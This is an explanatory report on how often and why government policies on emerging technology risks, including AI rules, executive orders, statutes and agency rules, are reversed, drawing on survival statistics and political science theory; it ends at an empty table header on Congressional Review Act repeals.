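# How quickly policy consensuses on emerging technology risk reverse, and why

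## What counts as a policy consensus, and when it has reversed

Governments usually have to decide what to do about a new technology before anyone knows how dangerous it is. They may ban it, license it, fund research into its risks or leave it alone, and they may undo that decision years later. Political scientists study this undoing as repeal, termination or "policy dismantling", and much of their evidence comes from taxes, welfare and environmental law. Gene editing, cryptocurrencies and artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same questions about when and why governments undo their policies.

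The measured speed of reversal depends heavily on what one counts as a policy, what one counts as a reversal, and when one dates it. Many laws outlive the people who wrote them. The Administrative Procedure Act, which Congress passed in 1946, still governs how American agencies make rules. Rules on new technologies often last only a year or two. President Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than fifteen months later. Technology policy may be more fragile, but at least part of the gap may come from comparing a statute with a presidential order.

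### Whose agreement

A policy consensus is a position on a risk that the main parties or governments with power over it share and have acted on. The definition does not require experts to agree, and policy and expert agreement can each change without the other. Researchers often measure expert agreement by polling a panel against a threshold, for example that at least 70% of participants score an item near the top of a scale and fewer than 15% score it near the bottom.

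Agreement between parties is harder to define. *Reassessing Britain's 'Post-War Consensus'* traces a long dispute over whether Labour and the Conservatives shared a consensus from 1945 to the 1970s. Both parties kept the welfare state and a mixed economy, but critics argue that their aims differed, since Labour sought a more equal society and the Conservatives meant to preserve some inequalities. Several historians have settled on a "relative, rather than absolute" consensus, in which the parties disagreed within shared limits. The political scientists Dennis Kavanagh and Peter Morris, as summarised by the teaching site Britpolitics, consider only what party leaders do in government, not what backbenchers and members believe.

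The Kavanagh and Morris test suits the study of reversals because outsiders can observe conduct and date it. But a party that does not agree with a law may still leave it alone because repeal is difficult. A vote in which both parties supported the policy is better evidence of consensus, as is a new government's decision to renew a policy it could easily have dropped.

Many apparent collapses of consensus fail even the looser test. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes an order of April 1992 in which President George H. W. Bush made federal contractors tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed it in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in January 2009. Policy changed each time the presidency passed to the other party, but there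 was no consensus to reverse because the two parties disagreed throughout.

Among governments, "consensus" as a procedural rule means that no state objects, which is too strict a test for this report. The rules of the conference on the Arms Trade Treaty required adoption by consensus, and Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the text. Some states argued that overwhelming support was enough. Dipublico's *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?* recounts that the conference president ruled it was not. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by majority vote a few days later. Consensus on a technology risk depends on whether the governments that could build or block the technology agree, and a few objectors may or may not be among them.

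### Who can undo what

An instrument is the legal form of a policy. U.S. instruments are listed below, roughly from hardest to easiest to undo.

Unless a statute sets its own timing, it takes effect on enactment and stays in force until Congress repeals or amends it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation* explains. Repeal requires passage by both houses and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Each house and the president is a veto point, a person or body whose consent a change requires. Courts can also strike down a statute as unconstitutional.

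The agency rule comes next. It has the force of law but comes from a body such as the Environmental Protection Agency. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) describes how an agency normally withdraws one. The agency must publish a proposal, take public comments, publish a final decision and wait at least 30 days. It must then be ready to persuade a court that it had good reasons and considered the people who had relied on the old rule. Congress can also overturn or block a rule through ordinary legislation, by cutting off the money to carry it out, or through the Congressional Review Act, a fast-track procedure that still requires approval by both houses and, according to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential signature or a veto override.

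Treaties are hard to place in this order because changing the text takes the agreement of other countries, but leaving usually takes only one government and a notice period, often of six or twelve months. American presidents have left treaties without a Senate vote. An executive order is easier to reverse, since any president can revoke a predecessor's order by signing another. Guidance, in which an agency explains how it reads the law or means to enforce it, generally has no binding force, and the agency can withdraw it without notice or comment. Voluntary pledges are the easiest to reverse, because a company can drop its pledge without anyone's permission.

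A policy's legal form affects how quickly it can be reversed, even when the content is identical. In 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to adopt internal rules on how they issue guidance. President Biden revoked the order on his first day in office, but the agencies' rules took longer to undo. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), agencies then began to rescind their rules, but some had adopted them through notice and comment, and the Department of Energy went through that process again to rescind its own.

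The ranking also changes with the country. In the European Union, only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose legislation. Gravey and Jordan report in *Policy dismantling at EU level* that when Britain held the rotating presidency of the member states' council in 1992 and wanted to cut environmental law, it had to ask the Commission's president, Jacques Delors, for a list of possible cuts. The list it received contained only proposals that had not yet become law, 20 in all.

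### Forms of undoing

A reversal removes a policy's main requirement or gives it the opposite aim. Repeal is the clearest example. Annulment by a court also counts, though its causes are different, because judges can strike down a rule that both parties still want. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) lists court rulings, defunding and sunset clauses (expiry dates in the law itself) as other ways to undo a statute, but its dataset covers only repeals. Counting only repeals will make laws look longer-lived than counting every kind of ending.

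*Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of rules on misinformation around the world, records each substantive amendment as a new instrument and uses a separate status field for instruments that have ended, 34 so far. Separating amendments from endings is right for measuring reversal. But the status field groups repealed, withdrawn, superseded and annulled rules together, so it doesn't distinguish a government that abandoned its rule from one that replaced it with a stricter one.

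A temporary delay is not a reversal. The first Trump administration told agencies to postpone by 60 days any published rule that had not yet taken effect, for the stated purpose of reviewing the rules (Congressional Research Service, 2025). But Bowers and Sheffner report that courts have held that suspending a rule can amount to repealing it. A policy is reversed in substance when it stays on the books but officials stop enforcing, funding or following it. This includes a delay that officials keep renewing until nobody prepares for the rule any more. Presidents who lack the votes in Congress can reverse a policy in substance through budget cuts and appointments.

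Weakening is the hardest case to classify. Gravey and Jordan define dismantling broadly as "the cutting, diminution or removal of existing policy", which includes any loosening. Under a narrower definition, a policy has been reversed only if the people it targeted no longer have to do the main thing it required. By that definition, a government that reduces a compulsory safety test to every second year has amended the policy, while one that adds an exemption covering nearly every firm has reversed it.

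Two of the four dismantling strategies that Gravey and Jordan take from earlier work cause particular trouble for anyone counting. In "symbolic dismantling" politicians announce cuts and never make them, so a count based on speeches will find reversals that did not occur. In "dismantling by default" they do nothing while circumstances change. A rule that covers only machines above a certain power, for instance, loses its grip once smaller machines become just as dangerous. No one has decided anything and there is no day to mark on a calendar, yet the protection has gone. Fast-moving technologies are especially open to this. (The other two strategies are open, active cuts and moving a policy to another level of government.)

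Policies replaced under a new name need the same care. David Lewis, a political scientist who traced the fate of American federal agencies, faced this problem when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission and gave its remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) counts an agency as surviving if it only changed its name or moved whole into a larger one, and as terminated if it lost its name, place and function together. The equivalent test for a policy is whether its main requirement survives in the new text.

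A reversal can also make policy stricter. A government that decides to leave a technology alone and later bans it has reversed its policy, as has one that lifts a ban. Gravey and Jordan note that some EU environmental policies were stricter after attempted reform than before. Tightening an existing limit is only an amendment, but a study that counts only deregulation will miss reversals towards control and will probably misjudge why reversals happen.

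### Dating a reversal

A rule's lifespan can have more than one correct measurement, depending on which dates mark its start and end. In a hypothetical case, an agency publishes a rule on 1 March 2030, and it takes effect on 1 September. On 1 February 2031, a new government announces that the rule will be repealed. The agency publishes the final repeal on 1 December 2031, and the repeal takes effect on 1 January 2032. The rule lasted five months if measured from legal effect to the announcement of repeal, but twenty-two months if measured from first publication to legal end.

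Executive orders leave less room for this because they take effect when the president issues them, though the White House sometimes announces one while officials are still drafting it. A signed order can still fail to achieve its aim. In his first week in office, President Obama signed an order meant as a first step towards closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility, which was still open fifteen years later.

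The most workable convention is to measure a policy's lifetime from the signature, final vote or publication that adopted it to the one that reversed it. By that count the invented rule lasted twenty-one months. Every instrument has such dates, including pledges, and the convention also works for a rule that a government cancels before it takes effect, which would otherwise have a negative lifetime. If a court annuls the policy, the end date is the date of the judgment. If the policy is reversed in substance, the end date is that of the earliest document showing that enforcement or funding stopped, or a range if there is no such document. Announcement dates should be recorded separately, because companies may stop preparing on the day they hear the news.

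### Ten invented policies

Suppose governments adopt ten policies between 2026 and 2030, each on 1 January, and an observer follows them until the end of 2030. By then five have reversed and five are still in force. The table lines them up by age.

| Year of life | In force and under observation at the start | Reversals in the year | Hazard rate | Estimated share surviving to year's end | Observation ends, still in force |
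|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 90% | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 67.5% | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 54% | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 40.5% | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 40.5% | 3 |

The hazard rate is the chance that a policy still in force at the start of a year reverses during it. In the second year it is 2 out of 8, or 25%. Only eight policies enter that year because one has already reversed and another, adopted in January 2030, has not reached its second year. The 2030 policy is censored, meaning we know it lasted at least a year but not how much longer it will last. The surviving share is the product of the yearly chances of survival, so after two years it is 0.90 × 0.75, or 67.5%. The half-life is the time it takes for half the policies to reverse (the term can also mean the time it takes for half of a policy's effect to fade). Here it falls in the fourth year, when the surviving share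 drops from 54% to 40.5%.

Averaging only the five policies that ended, and counting each to the end of its final year, gives a lifetime of 2.4 years, which is too short because it leaves out the five survivors. Concluding that half of all policies last five years because five of the ten still stand overstates how long they last, since two of those five have been in place for much less than five years.

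A single rate is often easier to use. The ten policies were at risk for a total of 30 policy-years (10 + 8 + 5 + 4 + 3) and five were reversed, so the average hazard is about 17% a year. If the hazard h is constant, the half-life is t = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − h), the solution to (1 − h)^t = 0.5. The half-life is 3.8 years at a hazard of 17% and 34 years at 2%. Because there are so few policies, one more reversal in the fifth year would raise the average hazard to 20%.

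The risk that a policy will be reversed is seldom the same every year. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) found that the risk of termination for American federal agencies peaked about five years after their creation, and Lewis found that it rose when an agency's opponents gained power. A policy with a 5% risk of reversal in each of its first three years and a 50% risk in the fourth, when a hostile party takes office, has a 43% chance of lasting all four. A forecaster who assumed a steady 19% risk a year would get the same four-year figure, but would overstate the risk in each of the first three years and greatly understate it in the fourth.

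### Why famous reversals mislead

Research on government agencies shows how sampling can distort estimates of how long institutions last. In 1976, Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 federal agencies had ended, about 6%, which supported a belief that agencies are nearly immortal. Lewis pointed out that Kaufman's sample left out every agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973, so it missed many short-lived agencies. Lewis followed all 426 agencies that the government's manual listed as created between 1946 and 1997, and reported that 62% had ended (his count of 251 makes it 59%). He concedes that his method assumes every surviving agency will eventually end, and some may not.

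A collection of famous reversals has the opposite bias. It leaves out the policies that held, so it has no denominator for calculating a hazard rate. It also favours quick, well-publicised cases, because a government that scraps a rule after eight months is more likely to make the news than one that quietly drops a rule after nineteen years. Of the ten invented policies, such a collection might well include only the three that were reversed within two years.

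Looking only at reversals can also make policies on young technologies seem shorter-lived than they are. Any policy adopted in 2023 and reversed by the end of 2026 necessarily lasted less than four years, while a policy from the same year that will last for thirty years won't appear on a list of reversals until the 2050s. The fact that every reversed AI policy was short-lived is therefore, on its own, almost no evidence that AI policies in general are short-lived. Researchers can avoid this distortion by listing every policy of a given kind that governments adopted in a given period before looking up what became of any of them, and then following the dull ones as carefully as the famous ones.

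## Why policies hold or reverse: the main explanations and what each predicts

Counting reversals gives a rate but doesn't explain it. Political scientists and economists have offered several explanations, most of which they developed for welfare programmes, budgets or monetary policy. A simple inequality makes them easier to compare. A government keeps a safety rule as long as

H + R > C + G

where H is the expected harm that the rule avoids, R is the political cost of repealing it, C is the cost of complying with it, and G is the ground the country loses to rivals by having it. All four are estimates in the minds of the people in power and may be far from the truth. Nobody can measure them in a common unit, so the inequality can't forecast anything by itself, but it does help to show what each explanation is about.

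### Consent and entrenchment

The inequality describes a single decision-maker, but most laws need the consent of several. Tsebelis (1995) compares how easily different political systems can change policy in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, using the term "veto player" for a veto point. When one person decides, policy moves to whatever that person likes best, and moves again when a successor takes over. When two people decide, policy changes only if both prefer the new policy to the present one. Tsebelis argues that policy becomes more stable as the number of veto players grows, as their views diverge, and as each becomes more united internally.

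Suppose each of three veto players has a 20% chance of favouring repeal in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all three favour it is 0.8%. If one party controls all three and they think alike, the chance is 20%. Presidential orders, which a president can revoke alone, should therefore be revoked soon after a president with different views takes office, while statutes on the same subject should mostly survive. If orders outlasted changes of party about as often as statutes did, that would count against the theory. The theory is less useful for predicting whether a president will use the power to revoke, since Tsebelis points out that the potential for change does not guarantee change.

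The claim about internal unity looks doubtful for repeals. Ragusa reports in *Undoing Past Policies* that Congress repeals more when the majority party is united. The claim and this finding may be compatible, because lawmakers writing a new law can trade votes and adjust the text until enough of them agree, so even a divided party has many possible deals. A repeal usually only restores what came before, which leaves a divided party little to bargain with.

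Repeal can also become politically harder over time. Drawing on Paul Pierson's *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), Ragusa argues that a law creates groups that benefit from it and citizens who would resent losing it. Repeal then imposes large losses on a few people and spreads small gains over many, so a politician who backs it stands to lose more support than they gain.

Safety rules often lack such defenders. They protect the general public, most of whom will never know that they avoided an accident, while the firms that pay for the rules know what they cost. The political scientist Eric Patashnik studied reforms with this weakness, made on behalf of the general public without the support of powerful interest groups, as Kelman (2008) describes them in *How to sustain reforms*. According to Princeton University Press's summary of Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk*, the reforms that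 lasted broke up the "policy subsystem", the circle of officials and interest groups around the old policy, and changed the politics of the issue.

Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, offers an example of a policy that lasted and one that was reversed. When the programme was created, President Johnson was confident that seniors would mobilise to protect their new benefits, as Patashnik and Zelizer recount, and it became a great political success. A 1988 reform charged the elderly premiums immediately for long-term care they would receive later. Their protests led to its repeal, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. Most safety rules resemble the 1988 reform in that their costs come immediately, while their benefits come later and are hard to see.

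If entrenchment matters, the rate at which surviving policies are reversed should fall as they age, and fall faster for rules that made firms invest in staff, equipment or testing. But weak policies tend to be reversed early, which lowers the rate among those that remain even if no individual policy becomes more secure. A better test would compare rules of the same age in which people have invested different amounts.

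Some cases don't fit these explanations neatly. In *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, Mayhew and Yan (2025) identify three major drives since 1900 to repeal an American domestic measure. Only the one against Prohibition succeeded, in 1933, fourteen years after ratification, and opposition had been growing through the 1920s. Beneficiaries don't always save a policy. Eighteen House Republicans asked their Speaker not to repeal the clean-energy tax credits in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act "prematurely", and Ragusa gave the law a good chance of surviving. But Congress ended or shortened many of the credits in July 2025.

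### Attention

Officials do not continually reassess their policies. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* attributes both long stability and sudden change to governments' limited attention, a theory known as punctuated equilibrium. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones explain the stable periods by negative feedback, in which pressure from one side provokes opposing pressure, much as a thermostat responds to cold with heat. In positive feedback, each change makes the next more likely. For example, politicians discuss an issue because the public is worried, which makes the public worry more. Another of their examples is the settlement that cost American tobacco companies hundreds of billions of dollars, which grew out of legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others copied.

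Negative feedback can also work against a rule. Baumgartner and Jones cite work by Christopher Wlezien suggesting that the public becomes more conservative when policy is too liberal for its taste, and vice versa. A strict new rule might therefore create some of the demand for a looser one.

According to this theory, a rule can look secure for years while the case for it weakens, because nobody with power is paying attention, and then be reversed suddenly. Reversals should cluster across several agencies or countries, and should often seem out of proportion to the news that triggered them. Steady loosening in small, evenly spaced steps would count against the theory. The theory is little help in predicting when a reversal will happen, and it is hard to refute because it allows for both stability and sudden change.

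In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs proposed a rough "issue-attention cycle". A problem at first gets little notice, then causes alarm and enthusiasm. People next realise what a solution would cost, their interest declines, and the issue enters a quieter "post-problem" stage. If politicians pass a safety rule during the alarm, its costs would become clear just as its supporters lose interest. In the inequality, C becomes visible while H seems to shrink. Reversals should then follow peaks in public attention, and rules passed at the peak should be more likely to be reversed than rules passed quietly.

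Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the cycle in 2,071 creations, replacements and closures of American federal organisations from 1933 to 1982. This activity had a clear peak decade in almost every policy area. In seven of the twelve areas that they could compare with opinion polls, it peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the following decade. But in five areas that they single out, activity was still 66% higher on average after the peak decade than before it, and replacements of existing bodies made up a larger share.

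This is some evidence that institutions outlast the enthusiasm that created them. It is weak evidence about fast reversals, because data grouped by decade could easily miss a policy that lasted eighteen months, and an agency can survive while its rules change completely.

### Broken promises and races

A government may have good reason to break a promise even without an election, new information or a change of mind. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built. If people believed the government would never pay for dams, they would not build there. But they expect the government to protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and the government then pays for the dams.

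The simplest version of their model has two periods. In the first, people decide what to do partly by predicting what the government will do in the second. By the second period those choices are fixed, so a government that picks the best policy available at that point ignores how expectations of its policy influenced them. The result is worse than if the government had been unable to change course.

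Something similar could happen to a safety rule. Suppose a government announces that from 2030 it will shut down any product that fails a test. Firms doubt that it will and sell untested products, hospitals and banks come to rely on them, and by 2030 enforcement would mean switching off products that millions of people use. The theory predicts that governments will abandon promises of future enforcement more often than requirements that apply immediately, and that the government that made the promise will often break it itself. If nearly all reversals followed a change of governing party, the theory would explain very little.

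Kydland and Prescott recommend rules that are simple, so that any departure is obvious, and slow to change. They suggest that Congress could legislate economic rules that take effect only after two years. For a safety rule, such a delay could backfire by giving opponents two years to overturn the rule before anyone has spent money on complying.

The remaining term, G, depends on what other countries do. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race to build the first powerful AI, and note that the model can apply to other races with a large prize for finishing first. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

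Capability ranges from 0 to μ, and "enmity", e, ranges from 0 if a team does not mind who wins to 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety (s = 1) if the formula gives more than 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%, while five teams choose 0.2 and the risk is 80%. With two teams, halving enmity to 0.5 reduces the risk to zero.

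The race is more dangerous when every team can see the others' capabilities. With two teams at full enmity, this information raises the risk from 50% to 67%. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity level, e. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6. If a rival's breakthrough cuts the lead to 0.2, the leader's safety level also falls to 0.2.

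Applied to governments, the model predicts that a leading country will loosen its rules when a rival catches up and keep them while its lead is comfortable. A country that loosened its rules while pulling ahead would contradict this. The analogy is loose, because the model has one race with one winner, and its competitors don't face elections. It hardly applies to pesticides, where coming first brings no comparable prize.

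### Four shocks to an invented rule

Suppose a government requires firms to test a new technology before they sell it. Its leaders put H at 40, R at 25, C at 30 and G at 15, in arbitrary points. The case for keeping the rule is worth 65 and the case for repeal is worth 45, so the rule stays. Each event in the table happens separately, starting from these values.

| Event | Term that changes | H + R | C + G | Result |
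|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party that campaigned against the rule wins an election | R falls from 25 to 3 | 43 | 45 | Repeal |
| Competitiveness shock: two large firms announce that they are moving abroad | C rises from 30 to 52 | 65 | 67 | Repeal |
| Rival-state breakthrough | G rises from 15 to 40 | 65 | 70 | Repeal |
| An untested product kills fifty people in another country | H rises from 40 to 70 | 95 | 45 | Rule stays, with a wider margin |

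Real events usually change more than one term. For example, the new governing party may also believe that the danger was always exaggerated, which lowers H. If a legislature has to consent, the rule is reversed only if the sum shifts against it there too.

The order of events matters too. Just after the accident, the rule would survive the competitiveness shock and the breakthrough together, by 95 to 92. If memories of the accident fade and H slips back to 40, the same two shocks would end it. An accident could also lower H if it involved a product that had passed the test, because that would suggest that testing doesn't work. Rules that do work can lose support, because after enough years without an accident people may conclude that there was never much danger.

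### Why rules on new technologies start weak

The British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can easily change its course but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing course is slow and expensive.

If a government responds by acting early, its rule is as new as the technology. No firm has built a testing laboratory, no inspector has a career that depends on the rule, and no insurer asks for the certificate, so R is low. H rests on forecasts, which a single reassuring study might change substantially. Meanwhile, the industry gains customers, investors and lobbyists, so C rises. In the invented case, if R grows by 3 points a year and C by 6, the margin of 20 disappears during the seventh year, even without a shock.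 If the two rates are swapped, the margin grows by 3 points a year and the rule becomes more secure.

If technology rules seem fragile because they are not well entrenched, they should reverse sooner than older kinds of rule, even when the legal form is the same.

### When reversal is the right decision

Some early rules should be reversed. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) argues that regulators know little about an emerging technology at first and that the technology keeps changing. It recommends adaptive regulation as the default, with regulators planning from the start to review their rules and update them as they learn. Leaving rules unchanged also has drawbacks. According to the think tank AEI, American states' public utility commissions, an innovation of the early twentieth century, now often work through legalistic procedures and outdated planning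 frameworks. A very low hazard rate, meaning that policies are rarely reversed, could be a sign that regulators are not learning.

But repeal often has little to do with learning. Ragusa found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they are defective, and dismisses lawmakers' claims to be removing bad legislation as "cheap talk". Repeals were more likely when a united majority had just returned from a long spell out of power, which fits the partisan explanation better. The finding covers only formal repeals by Congress. Lawmakers who have learned something may well prefer to amend a law, and a study of repeals would not count that as learning.

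Adaptive regulation also faces Kydland and Prescott's problem, since firms that expect a rule to change may put off complying with it. A government could reduce the problem by deciding in advance how the rule will be revised. For instance, a testing requirement might lapse after three years if fewer than 1% of products fail, and become stricter if more than 5% do. Firms would then know what could change the rule, and outsiders could check whether a later reversal followed the test results or an election.

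## Statistical studies of how long laws and executive orders last

Congress seldom repeals a major law. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (Birkhead and Ragusa, 2015) lists 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, about 1.3 per two-year Congress. No government publication lists repeals, so Birkhead and Ragusa searched newspapers, reference books and other texts of the time. Their list includes the repeal of the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s and of several New Deal laws in the 1990s.

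Converting the count into a hazard rate also requires the number of major laws in force, but any reasonable guess gives a low rate. If an average of 50 major laws were in force each year, the hazard would be about 1.3% a year, and with 300 it would be about 0.2%. Even the higher rate implies a half-life of more than fifty years.

### Which laws Congress repeals, and when

Birkhead and Ragusa used survival analysis, a method epidemiologists use to study how long patients live with an illness. It allows for censoring and estimates how much each circumstance raises or lowers the hazard rate.

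Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended. Repeal was more likely once voters had replaced the coalition that passed the law, and less likely when the House and Senate were far apart politically, as the theory of veto points predicts. But party strength had the largest effects. LegBranch gives the example of 1995, when Republicans took over both chambers after decades mostly in the minority. According to the model, a rise of one standard deviation in their unity increased the chance of repeal by 208%, roughly tripling it. For a party that had already controlled both chambers for ten years, greater unity did not change the chance of repeal.

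Ragusa describes one party's control of the presidency and both chambers of Congress as only a weak predictor of repeal, because a divided majority can waste its time in power on internal disputes.

Laws are most likely to be repealed within ten years of enactment, and the probability then drops sharply. In earlier work on landmark laws, Ragusa found that the risk of repeal rises for a while after enactment before it falls. A likely reason for the initial rise is that the people who passed a law usually stay in power for the first few years.

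The ten-year window is an average, and some of the best-known repeals fall well outside it. Ragusa's main example of a united, newly ascendant majority is the Republican Congresses that followed the 1994 election. They repealed a welfare programme dating from 1935, the national speed limit of 1974, and the core of the Glass-Steagall Act, which had separated commercial from investment banking since 1933. All three were at least 21 years old. In contrast, Congress repealed the 1988 Medicare reform a year after passing it, which an Econlib article cites as a case that does not meet all of Ragusa's conditions. The same party controlled both chambers in both years.

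Ragusa and Birkhead also sorted every bill introduced over a 60-year period into new laws, amendments, reauthorisations, spending bills and repeals. Repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber. This is good evidence that repeal is difficult, but it may exaggerate the difficulty because politicians introduce some repeal bills to please supporters, without expecting them to pass. Congress held more than fifty votes on repealing the Affordable Care Act between 2013 and 2016. Republicans failed to repeal it even after they won the presidency, but in 2017 they cut the penalty for going without health insurance to zero. A count of repeals doesn't include that change, even though the change left one of the law's central requirements with no force.

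*The roots of legislative durability*, a doctoral dissertation, traces how long 268,935 provisions of federal law lasted, covering everything Congress passed from 1789 to 2012. Congress had usually deliberated at length on the provisions that lasted longest and sent them through several committees, rather than rushing them through in the last moments of a session. These provisions were also less likely to be in bills on unrelated subjects. How long a provision lasted also depended partly on later changes in party control and on whether the public wanted a more or less active government.

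Congress may deliberate at length on subjects where a broad compromise is available, and the compromise would then explain both the long deliberation and the law's long life. A link between the two therefore does not show that slower lawmaking makes laws last longer. Counting provisions can also understate how much a law has changed, since a law with 200 provisions would look almost intact after losing the one that matters most.

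### Executive orders

Presidents have left most executive orders alone, though they can revoke one with a signature. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) uses survival analysis on orders from 1937 to 2013, accounting for both features fixed at signing and later changes in the political climate. It finds that orders were more likely to be revoked under presidents who disagreed with the one who signed them. Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* finds that orders written during conflict between the branches of government last longer, and attributes this to their higher quality and wider support.

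Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, extended the data to nearly 6,500 orders signed between 1937 and January 2021. Presidents had revoked roughly 1,600 of them, or about 25%. In the supplement, they report correcting several errors in the earlier data, including 65 orders with the wrong revoking president. They got broadly similar results when they reran Thrower's models on the corrected data, but they could make most of the effects positive, negative or insignificant by adding or dropping control variables. The effect of disagreement between presidents held up best.

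One reason for the instability is that presidents often revoke orders in batches. An order President Reagan signed in 1986 revoked more than 360 others, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. The White House called them "obsolete or inactive" at the time. A survival model treats these revocations as separate decisions, although Reagan made only one and it changed very little.

Lowande and Poznansky examined whether a president revoked an executive order during the next full presidential term. The average chance of revocation was 11%. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if one party had controlled both Congress and the presidency when the order was signed.

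The risk of revocation cannot have stayed at 11% a term. About 1,900 of the orders in the main analysis are Franklin Roosevelt's. If presidents had revoked 11% of the surviving ones in each of the nineteen terms between 1945 and 2021, they would have revoked about 1,700 of them, which is more than the number actually revoked from all presidents combined. Either the risk falls steeply as orders age or Roosevelt's orders were unusually safe from the start, and probably both are true.

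#### What "never revoked" hides

The 75% figure is censored, meaning that it counts every order not yet revoked as a survivor, however recent the order is. An order from 1940 had eighty years in which a president might revoke it, while one from December 2020 had almost none. Some survivors will be revoked later, so the share that presidents never revoke will be lower than 75%. Censoring mainly affects newer orders. Trump signed 221 orders between January and mid-December 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Trump has already issued more executive orders this year than he did* (2025), and no president from another party has had a chance to revoke any of them. Adding them to the sample would raise the share of survivors even though orders would be no less likely to be revoked eventually.

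The results also depend on the period studied. *Between Two Fires*, a study of presidents' power to change policy on their own, covers orders signed from 1949 to 2013, which excludes Roosevelt's. Presidents later altered half of these orders. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders counted in more than one group. These labels are imprecise because no procedure requires a president to say "revoke" instead of "supersede".

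Many surviving orders have also already taken effect, so revoking them would change little. Lowande and Poznansky classed 41% of orders as having "immutable" outcomes, which are hard to undo, such as land sales, property transfers and staff assignments. Presidents revoked 21% of these orders and 30% of the others.

An order that counts as revoked can still have a lasting effect. In 2015, for example, President Obama recalled certain military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers, from local police forces. President Trump revoked the order in 2017. By then the Defense Department had scrapped most of the recalled equipment, and a National Guard unit in Michigan had blown up some of the vehicles during target practice. The total value of controlled equipment held by police fell slightly in the eighteen months after the revocation.

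Such orders were the majority until the early 1950s but have been about one in five since the Reagan years. Most of the recent orders set up processes or change how officials do their work, so they resemble the group that presidents revoke more often. An order that tells agencies to draft safety standards also belongs in that group.

Presidents of the same party as the signer revoked most of the revoked orders, including 29% that the signer revoked himself. Some of these revocations must have been changes of mind, but many will have been replacements or tidying up. The share of orders that an opponent deliberately reversed is therefore well below 25%.

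#### Orders that change with the party

The union-notice orders described earlier show the opposite pattern. The three that presidents reversed lasted ten months, eight years and just under eight years, and each ended within about a month of a change of party in the White House. Their average reversal rate was about 18% a year, but almost all of the risk came at those handovers. Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236* describes a similar swing in the rules for federal employees' unions. Trump restricted the unions in 2018, Biden reversed the restrictions, and Trump restricted the unions again in 2025.

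Until recently, presidents revoked few of their predecessors' orders. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, and Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009. Trump revoked eleven of Obama's 276 orders (4%) in 2017. Quartz reports that Biden then revoked over 60 earlier directives, including some proclamations, in his first hundred days. In the year from January 2025, Trump revoked 104 of Biden's 162 executive orders (64%), according to The Washington Times (2026). That share is nearly six times the average that Lowande and Poznansky found for a full term.

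Their average therefore looks too low today for an order that the other party dislikes and that faces a change of president. It may look reasonable again in twenty years if 2025 proves exceptional. So far, two transitions, in 2021 and 2025, have brought unusually many revocations, and the second was much more thorough.

Biden's AI order was among the 104. Most of his orders on other subjects were also revoked, so its short life is weaker evidence that technology policy is fragile than it first appears. The Washington Times also notes that his infrastructure law and the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, remained untouched. This is a useful comparison of laws with executive orders because the same new president inherited both, although Republicans had their own reasons to support roads and chip factories.

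### Agency rules and the Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress remove a recent rule much faster than the agency could withdraw it. Members have 60 days after an agency reports a rule to introduce a resolution of disapproval. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congress Reviewed* (2025) explains that the resolution needs only a simple majority in each house and the president's signature to void the rule immediately. A fast-track procedure in the Senate keeps opponents from blocking the vote.

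Two other features make the Act powerful after an election. A "lookback" provision lets a new Congress review rules from roughly the last 60 working days of the previous Congress, a period that can cover several months. Once Congress has overturned a rule, the agency may not issue another that is "substantially similar", according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. A later administration that wants the rule back may have to persuade Congress to pass a new law.

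Congress had used the Congressional Review Act to repeal only one rule before 2017, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Half of 2025's public laws are Biden rule killers*. Ballotpedia (2025) counts 42 repeals by 11 December 2025, and Trump signed 38 of those resolutions.

| Year | Rules overturned | President who signed | President whose agencies made the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
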